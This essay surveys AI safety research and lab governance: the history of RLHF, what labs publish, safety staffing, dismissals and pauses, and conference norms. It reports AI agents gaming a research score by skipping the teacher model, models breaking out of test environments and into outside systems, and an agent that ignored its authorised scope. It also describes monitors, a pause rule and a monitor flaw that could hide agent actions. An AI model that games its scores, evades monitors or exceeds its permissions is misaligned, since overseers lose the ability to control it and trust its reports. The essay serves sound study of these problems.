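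The reward model gives every clip a total score. If clip A scores a and clip B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is about 73 percent. If people keep choosing B, training adjusts the reward model until B scores higher. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win a game. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, since even attentive people make mistakes.

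The method needed human judgements on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers had to keep collecting judgements during training, because otherwise the system exploited weaknesses in the reward model.

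"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), whose authors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Shane Legg of DeepMind, opens with the hope of using reinforcement learning on many more tasks and mentions misalignment afterwards. The researchers had commercial as well as safety reasons to be interested in the technique, so companies did not later divert a pure safety technique to commercial ends.

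OpenAI then applied the method, now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then compared different answers the model gave to the same customer prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. On customers' prompts, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, with 175 billion.

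The meaning of "alignment" changed. In 2017 the researchers worried about a conflict between human values and a machine's objectives. In 2022 OpenAI described alignment as training a model to act in accordance with the user's intention, a definition that also fits the commercial goal of serving customers well.

### Safety success or commercial gift?

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended the work soon after ChatGPT's release in an online essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had seen RLHF as groundwork for the harder problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. In one proposed solution, called debate, two AI systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Christiano thought that researchers could not properly test such ideas until the basic method worked. By his account, most machine learning researchers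 he had spoken to before 2017 considered even that method impractical. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

A critic in the discussion replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use, and because people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations, without reinforcement learning, would have had nearly the same effect.

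The participants' evidence on this point was poor. Christiano had seen comparisons between two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had released, one trained on examples that people had rated highly and a later one trained with RLHF. The later version showed a real but modest improvement, though the underlying models may also have differed. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had behaved so erratically that he doubted it could be a viable product, but he relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

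Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the damage than it first appeared. The critic put total investment in AI for 2023, broadly defined, at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had increased this by 2 to 5 percent, and he guessed that OpenAI could have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks if it had not released ChatGPT. The critic thought the extra money would do more harm than the average AI investment because more of it would go directly towards building general AI.

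The critic also argued that if others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who developed it achieved nothing, and otherwise they sped up a dangerous technology. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but it also means he can't dismiss the harm by saying that someone else would have done the work, since that would dismiss much of the benefit too.

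RLHF was useful for safety, since it made models less likely to insult people or explain how to commit crimes. Within the field, though, it was a clear case of absorption. The labs adopted a method that came partly from alignment research, along with its vocabulary, and it helped the richest of them get richer without stopping them from doing anything they wanted to do. Delaney and colleagues expected the companies to concentrate more on the parts of this research that yield benefits quickly, such as RLHF, than on speculative parts such as debate, the work Christiano had wanted RLHF to make possible.

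### What the labs publish

Delaney and colleagues collected the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, reviewed the titles and abstracts, and assigned each of the 80 papers they found to the one category that fitted best. They also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its models more useful.

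| Research topic | Papers | What a company gains, according to Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | Much more helpful models |
| Interpretability (explaining a model's internal computations) | 19 | Better understanding of its models, and an advantage in hiring |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Customers can use models where errors are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence to show regulators and the public |
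| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Little, and the remedies could make models less capable |
| Honesty | 3 | More useful models |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little in the short term |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Fewer leaks of personal data and easier compliance |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Little, and possibly bad publicity |
| Interactions among AI systems | 0 | Some, though it is hard to say who is to blame for failures |
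| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | The option of using models it does not fully trust |

The commercial pattern is fairly clear, but the count misses some work. It included a paper only if a company's website linked to it, or if its first author worked at the company and its title contained certain terms. DeepMind's research on cooperation among AI systems met neither condition, so the zero in that row is misleading. The categories also hide differences between companies, since Anthropic produced 12 of the interpretability papers.

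Strauss and colleagues used a broader definition of safety and included universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort these into eight categories. They credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

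By this measure, the companies devoted 16 percent of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent for the universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Their lead came mostly from research on aligning and testing models before release. Universities did much more of the influential work on ethics and bias.

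Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that appear once people use a product, and found them in only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities'. They conclude that the companies severely neglect these risks, including hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. Their own table does not fully support this. The companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, compared with 28 from the universities. Since the universities published more than twice as many papers overall, accuracy made up about twice as large a share of the companies' papers.

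The companies published far fewer papers than the universities on medical uses (9 to 53) and misinformation (8 to 53). Customers complain when a chatbot makes mistakes in their code, whereas misinformation mostly harms people who are not the company's customers. But commercial pressure cannot explain every gap. Neither the companies nor the universities published anything on addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them, although families had already sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over harm to teenagers.

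The labs probably know more about these problems than their papers suggest. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports in which labs describe tests of a new model, which contain some of the missing information. The researchers belong to a project that campaigns for more disclosure, so it is unsurprising that they recommend companies open their records to outsiders, but their evidence is reasonable. They found signs that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a press report that DeepMind may be holding work back for competitive reasons, and add that the lab now also has to produce Google's Gemini models. But the decline was general, so some of it may have had a common cause.

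Newer studies confirm some of this picture but cover the labs themselves in less detail. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and finds that 83.1 percent of the links in its network fall within either safety or ethics, which is further evidence that the two fields are divided. The labs may reinforce this division but probably did not create it alone. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the companies' narrow focus could become the norm as more fields come to rely on AI. Its evidence about safety comes from Strauss and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

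### Staff and money

The 2025 headcount found only about 90 technical safety researchers at the frontier labs. Britain's AI Security Institute had about 50, more than any single lab, while METR had 31 and Apollo Research had 19. These three organisations, which specialise in testing models, together had slightly more technical safety staff than all the labs combined. Goodfire, a start-up that studies interpretability, had another 29.

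These figures are uncertain both inside and outside the labs. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that the headcount listed 10 people at the center when it had about 18. At the labs, the count depends on what qualifies as safety research. An engineer who uses human feedback to make a chatbot more helpful is doing alignment work in the labs' sense, but many safety advocates would call it product development.

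Spending is even harder to compare, because there is no public figure for the labs. But one percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would be about $163 million, more than philanthropists are thought to have given to AI safety in all of 2024. Universities cannot match such sums. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone in 2021, as much as the American government allocated to all non-defence academic research on AI.

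### Automating alignment research

Anthropic's recent experiments show what safety researchers gain by working inside a lab. In April 2026 the company reported that nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model had worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak model teaches a larger one. This resembles the problem people might one day face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The larger model scores 0 if it performs no better than its teacher, and 1 if it performs as well as it would have with correct answers to learn from.

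Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. The Claude agents, which could run experiments and share their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems that the agents had not seen and 0.47 on coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it with the system it uses to train its products.

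That August, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported more practical results. Claude agents tried to correct ten faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy, without making the models less capable. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect test score on average, compared with 20 percent for proposals from six experienced safety researchers.

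This comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because the agents could test and revise their ideas, submitting more than 150 attempts in one run, while the people had at most eight hours and no chance to revise. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method for deception did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, so at least one person had a good idea, which the average obscures. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison was unfair and suggests that Claude could find promising methods for people to refine.

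The most impressive result came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done that experiment without its help. Academics could have done much of the April study, however, because it used small open-weight models and cost less than many research grants. Anthropic published the code for both studies, which is also evidence that labs don't necessarily keep their safety work to themselves.

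The experiments could also narrow the field further. Agents need a score to optimize, so they work best on faults that researchers can already measure. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a test. Automation would therefore help most with the research that is already easiest, and problems without a score would still depend on people.

The agents also cheated. In April one found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and instructed the larger model to choose it without consulting the teacher. In August Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of the agents' work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39. The check is useful, but it relies on one Claude model to catch another, and Anthropic is only "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating.

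Outsiders would be better placed to find what the company missed, but they seldom check this kind of work. Navaie's small pilot found no outside verification. Nine of the ten alignment papers in it openly discussed their own limitations, but only one met his standard for transparency. Alignment researchers seem quite willing to admit weaknesses, but less able or willing to give others what they need to look for more.

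Some researchers distrust what the labs publish. One participant interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) objected that much of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial reason to make their models look robust, and that people believe it because they assume the labs have the best scientists. Another suspected that people in AI safety are prejudiced against traditional academia and think little good research has come from it. If safety researchers do think this, they will be slower to notice when an academic critic of the labs is right.

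### Company pressure or researchers' choice?

A list of publications shows what researchers worked on but not why. Strauss and colleagues blame the labs' focus on both commercial incentives and the ideas of people worried about existential risk, who tend to see the model itself as the source of danger. Either motive would lead to the same papers, because a company wants a well-behaved model to sell and a researcher who fears a takeover by misaligned AI wants to make the model safe before anyone uses it. The 2017 work on human feedback came before any lab had a chatbot to sell, so commercial pressure from that market can't explain the choice of topic.

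Some of the labs' work goes against their apparent interests. Anthropic researchers pioneered studies of deliberately misaligned models, although Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little reason to build them, since the results could alarm customers and encourage regulation. Delaney and colleagues also suggest that Anthropic's many interpretability papers may reflect the company's values and history more than general corporate incentives.

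These examples show that the researchers have some freedom, but not how much. A lab may allow an awkward project because its staff care about it, and still refuse others that nobody outside hears about. It may also hire people whose interests already suit the company, in which case it would never need to refuse anything. A better study could use public records to follow researchers before and after they joined a lab, and compare them with similar people who stayed at universities. Records of rejected projects and withheld papers would also help, but only the labs have them.

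## Can safety staff restrain the labs that employ them?

Safety staff have sometimes delayed a model or changed how a lab trains it, but no leading lab gives them the final decision. OpenAI paused training in 2026 only after its agents broke out of their test environments, which made the staff's warnings much harder to ignore.

### Research and decisions

A researcher can show that a model deceives its users, but other people decide whether the company releases it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, executives accept or reject it, and a board committee can overrule the executives. Researchers therefore rely mostly on informal influence.

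Safety staff have scarce skills, so labs compete to hire them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks her to say so to the companies she turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. The tactic also probably works best for practices that rivals can adopt with little sacrifice.

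Staff can also threaten to leave. OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 how powerful a mass threat is, but they used it to bring back the chief executive whom the board had dismissed. A safety team is too small to do the same on its own. The economist Albert Hirschman also observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to go, which leaves fewer people to complain.

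Public speech does a lab more harm, and labs have tried to limit it. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the demand after the news site Vox reported it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked labs in a public letter not to punish staff who warn the public about risks. California's SB 53 now protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to officials or to responsible people in the company, but not those who take it to a journalist or an independent researcher.

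Written rules help because a researcher can cite them instead of her own opinion. But executives write and interpret the rules, and can change them.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. This promise was weaker than it sounded, because it did not cover computing power OpenAI bought later, and managers could put off the team's share until a later year.

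*Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for graphics processors. Its sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He and Sutskever resigned that month, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic.

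The team had scarce skills, a public promise and a famous leader in Sutskever, though he had lost his board seat in the crisis six months earlier. It still depended on executives for graphics processors that the company could otherwise use to serve ChatGPT customers or train the next model. It most likely lost because of commercial interest.

OpenAI's later safety teams have had mixed fortunes.

| Team | Set up | Task | Outcome |
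|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | Controlling systems more intelligent than people | Dissolved in May 2024 |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | Testing models for catastrophic risks | Still operating, though OpenAI moved its first head to other work in 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | By 2024 | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Closed in October 2024, when its leader left |
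| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | Closed by February 2026 |

The safety team that OpenAI has kept is the one whose test results it needs before it can launch a model. The company can close a team without ending its work, since the members usually continue it elsewhere. But a team with its own head and budget can argue for resources more easily than researchers scattered among product groups.

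### Resignations and dismissals

Safety researchers who resign have often said that their employers were moving too fast. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. These departures attracted attention for a few days, but neither company announced a change in its plans.

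Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had more effect. He left days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, and warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. After he resigned, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed "pacing" AI research, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times. NDTV reported that he had left before his shares vested, so it would be hard to accuse him of trying to raise their value. His warning resembled earlier ones, but it came just after the public had read about hundreds of AI agents attacking a company.

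David Robinson, who said he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, also resigned in October. He argued in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI looks for problems after release and then improves its safeguards, an approach that by its nature "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

That same month Aleksander Madry, the first head of the Preparedness team, returned to OpenAI, which he had left in May to work on making AI more useful. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked him to come back and advise on how the pace of progress should affect the company's strategy. The incidents seem to have made his skills more valuable to OpenAI.

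But around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three other members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak as METR's technical contact. They had also been arguing for limits on how OpenAI designs its models. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and investigators can read these steps to see what a model was trying to do. Some new designs could reason for longer while writing less. Balesni and several colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read.

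On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, the company's investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help with its inquiry. The investigators asked to see the three employees' phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt and the three employees deny leaking anything.

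OpenAI says it dismissed three safety team members for breaking clear rules about sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says the company told him orally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the rules for the investigation were still being written while they worked on it.

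Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. OpenAI has good reason to protect its designs, and Anthropic also excludes model architectures from what its staff may tell METR. But even if the three broke a rule, the dismissals could discourage others, because OpenAI has not said publicly what they did wrong. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns. He has a stake in the dispute, and it is hard to measure how often people stay silent, but a careful employee would probably now hesitate before messaging an outside researcher.

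The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements give the assessors less access than Sam Altman had promised.

### Capability thresholds

Under their safety policies, labs are supposed to make some decisions before the pressure to release a model begins. A lab names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and promises to add certain safeguards if a model has the ability or if the tests cannot rule it out. The threshold is the level of ability at which the promise takes effect.

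Anthropic applied its Responsible Scaling Policy to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with filters that block such requests and stronger protection against theft of its weights. The policy added safeguards for the public but did not stop the release.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical needs them even during development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and its strictest security for all work on the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*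 (2026) reports that a significant amount of training and testing had to wait until it met these standards. This is good evidence that a written threshold can slow a lab down, though OpenAI made the finding within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, when it had other reasons to be careful.

The original 2023 version of Anthropic's policy promised to pause training if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds published safety goals and regular risk reports.

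Any lab that is behind can use Anthropic's defence that less careful rivals would take the lead, and the leader can seldom be sure how far ahead it is. OpenAI had already adopted a similar exception in 2025, which let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Safety staff who want to delay a model must therefore show that it is dangerous and also argue about what competitors are doing, which executives usually know more about.

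Companies also make their policies stricter. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework to cover training more fully, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). SB 53 makes such policies somewhat more binding by requiring large developers to follow what they publish, but developers may change a policy if they publish the new version and explain why.

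### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading labs published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that it asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Willison (2026) noted that it had 1,324 signatures within days, including 394 from OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues' count.

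The signatories included Pachocki and Sutskever, who now runs a lab called Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This many bosses agreed because the signatories were asking the government to prepare for a slowdown, not asking any lab to begin one. In this respect, the statement resembled the 2023 statement on extinction more than the letter calling for a six-month pause.

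In another, more specific letter that year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies not to loosen limits on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing to loosen its own limits. OpenAI still made a deal with the Pentagon, though it said the terms ruled out domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The staff may have made those limits more important to OpenAI.

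"Pacing the Frontier" did supply a slogan. Wang had coined the term "pacing", according to the dismissed researchers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adopted it six weeks later. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly aligned group of agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take control of computers across the whole internet.

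Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

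Altman agreed to match that commitment. Elon Musk also supported Amodei but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

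Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for everyone to slow down. The timing is a reason to look closely at the terms of its proposal, but it does not show that Amodei's worries were false. That summer's incidents probably best explain his essay, since both of his reasons concern them. The employees had already made it respectable for a chief executive to suggest slowing down.

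### The pauses of 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time.

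Under OpenAI's new safeguards, a monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This is the closest that safety staff have come to a formal right to stop training, but it applies only to suspicious activity in a particular run and does not let them decide whether OpenAI should train the model at all.

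OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company had also promised the Superalignment team 20 percent, but of a different and probably much larger total, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, it accepted a considerable cost within weeks of an incident, after refusing to give its safety researchers what it had promised them.

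A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood later described weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the patches.

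Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses better than staff pressure does. No American law required the pauses, although fear of lawsuits may have contributed. Safety staff still mattered, because the company needed people who understood the risks to design the new controls and judge when to resume.

Staff may have had more influence over GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back, since few customers would want an agent that ignores its instructions, and another attack could have been very expensive. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by December, so OpenAI kept its place in the market despite dropping the release.

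Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, after finding that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Its later delay is harder to explain. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision, and that the extra time had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

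Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that Anthropic's delay did the company little harm and helped its image. Its share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and it had released new versions of two models ten days before its shares began trading. Nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. The article grants that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus could lead to legal trouble.

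Much of this work would make sense for both commercial and safety reasons. Better security keeps dangerous models from being stolen and protects Anthropic's most valuable property. A reputation for caution also helps recruit researchers, which Amodei says is how safety practices spread from lab to lab. Staff could therefore have influenced the delay without making any demands. Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June is better evidence of restraint, since Amodei said the company had probably lost a significant part of its lead by doing so.

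Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training it. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days, but says that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately working on its successor. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise hopelessly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude after it takes off, the waits would total only 84 days.

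Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its training delay if he is not satisfied with its safety and security by January. An extension would be stronger evidence of restraint than the first six weeks of the delay, especially if a rival released a better model in the meantime.

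## Has AI safety changed what machine learning counts as good research?

AI safety now has a secure place at machine learning's main conferences, where safety researchers can publish and win prizes, but there is little sign that it has changed how reviewers judge other work. Researchers who make a model more capable still do not have to show that it is safe, though some conferences ask them to consider the harm it could do.

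### Conferences

The simplest measure of safety's standing is its share of accepted papers at the three leading general conferences: NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The figures below come from a language model that read the title and abstract of every accepted paper.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers among all accepted papers |
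|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The 2025 share is close to the 6.4 percent that Silva found at ten conferences. Both counts rely on a language model and a fairly narrow definition, so they could share mistakes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that researchers have not agreed on what counts as AI safety. Their own definition includes bias and privacy, and would give a much higher share.

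Most of the growth in safety papers comes from people outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available had one, although the search covered a limited list of organisations and would have missed some links.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose annual conference is one of the oldest in the field, has gone furthest in changing its formal rules. In 2024 it announced a special track on alignment, and alignment will be one of three technical tracks at its next conference, in February 2027. AAAI (2026) wants the track to put alignment questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Reviewers in the track ask whether a paper addresses a problem central to making AI safe, and whether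 its tests are good enough to show that the method helps.

Papers in the main track never have to meet these criteria. Authors must choose either the main track or the alignment track, and AAAI does not transfer papers between them. Papers in the alignment track are also exempt from some of the main track's expectations.

NeurIPS has made less room for AI safety than ICLR, which has a subject area whose name includes both alignment and safety. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) lists 21 topics, and neither safety nor alignment is among them. The nearest is "Socio-technical aspects of AI". The list is not exhaustive, though, and NeurIPS accepts safety papers under other headings. Britain's AI Security Institute presented ten papers at the 2025 conference, according to UK AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025).

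Safety papers have also won major awards. One of ICML's best papers of 2024 tested debate, the method of supervising AI that Paul Christiano had hoped his work on human feedback would make possible. One of ICLR's three outstanding papers of 2025 showed that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a model's answer, which helps explain why it is so easy to undo. Both papers were good machine learning by the usual standards, with clear experiments and measurable results.

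### Reviewing

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, including possible harms. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist. NeurIPS still requires the checklist but not a section on broader impacts, according to its handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026). Under the handbook, authors should consider possible harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, including the supplementary material.

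Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, contributors should consider whether people could foreseeably use their technology to "harm, injure or kill". NeurIPS can reject a paper for violating the code, but an author can satisfy this clause by considering the question and carrying on with the work. The rule on weapons is stricter, since NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make them more lethal.

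ICML has required an impact statement in recent years but has given authors a stock sentence to use when they see no consequences worth discussing. Such a rule may make some researchers reflect, but it can't do much to change which papers succeed.

A newer NeurIPS rule could help safety researchers, although it doesn't mention safety. Authors can now submit a paper as a "Negative Results" contribution, and reviewers get separate guidance for judging it. Many useful safety findings are negative, such as finding that a safeguard fails. However, NeurIPS warns that it will set a high bar for these papers.

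### System cards

System cards have changed the field's publishing habits more than impact statements have. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 described a test of whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. Leading American labs now usually publish test results on biological weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour when they release an important model. Few machine learning researchers would have considered such tests part of their job ten years ago.

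Labs have sometimes ignored the norm. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report weeks later, after criticism. The following month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. California's SB 53 has since made part of the practice compulsory by requiring large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model.

System cards are also unusual as scientific publications because the company chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what to publish, and no independent reviewer can demand another experiment. The norm therefore requires labs to disclose something about safety but lets them decide what counts as good evidence.

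### Universities and grants

Universities have given AI safety some of the outward features of an ordinary academic subject. Both chairs of AAAI's alignment track, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Mitchell Gordon, work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stanford and other universities teach courses on AI safety, though charities such as the Center for AI Safety also run their own. There is no official count of professorships in the subject.

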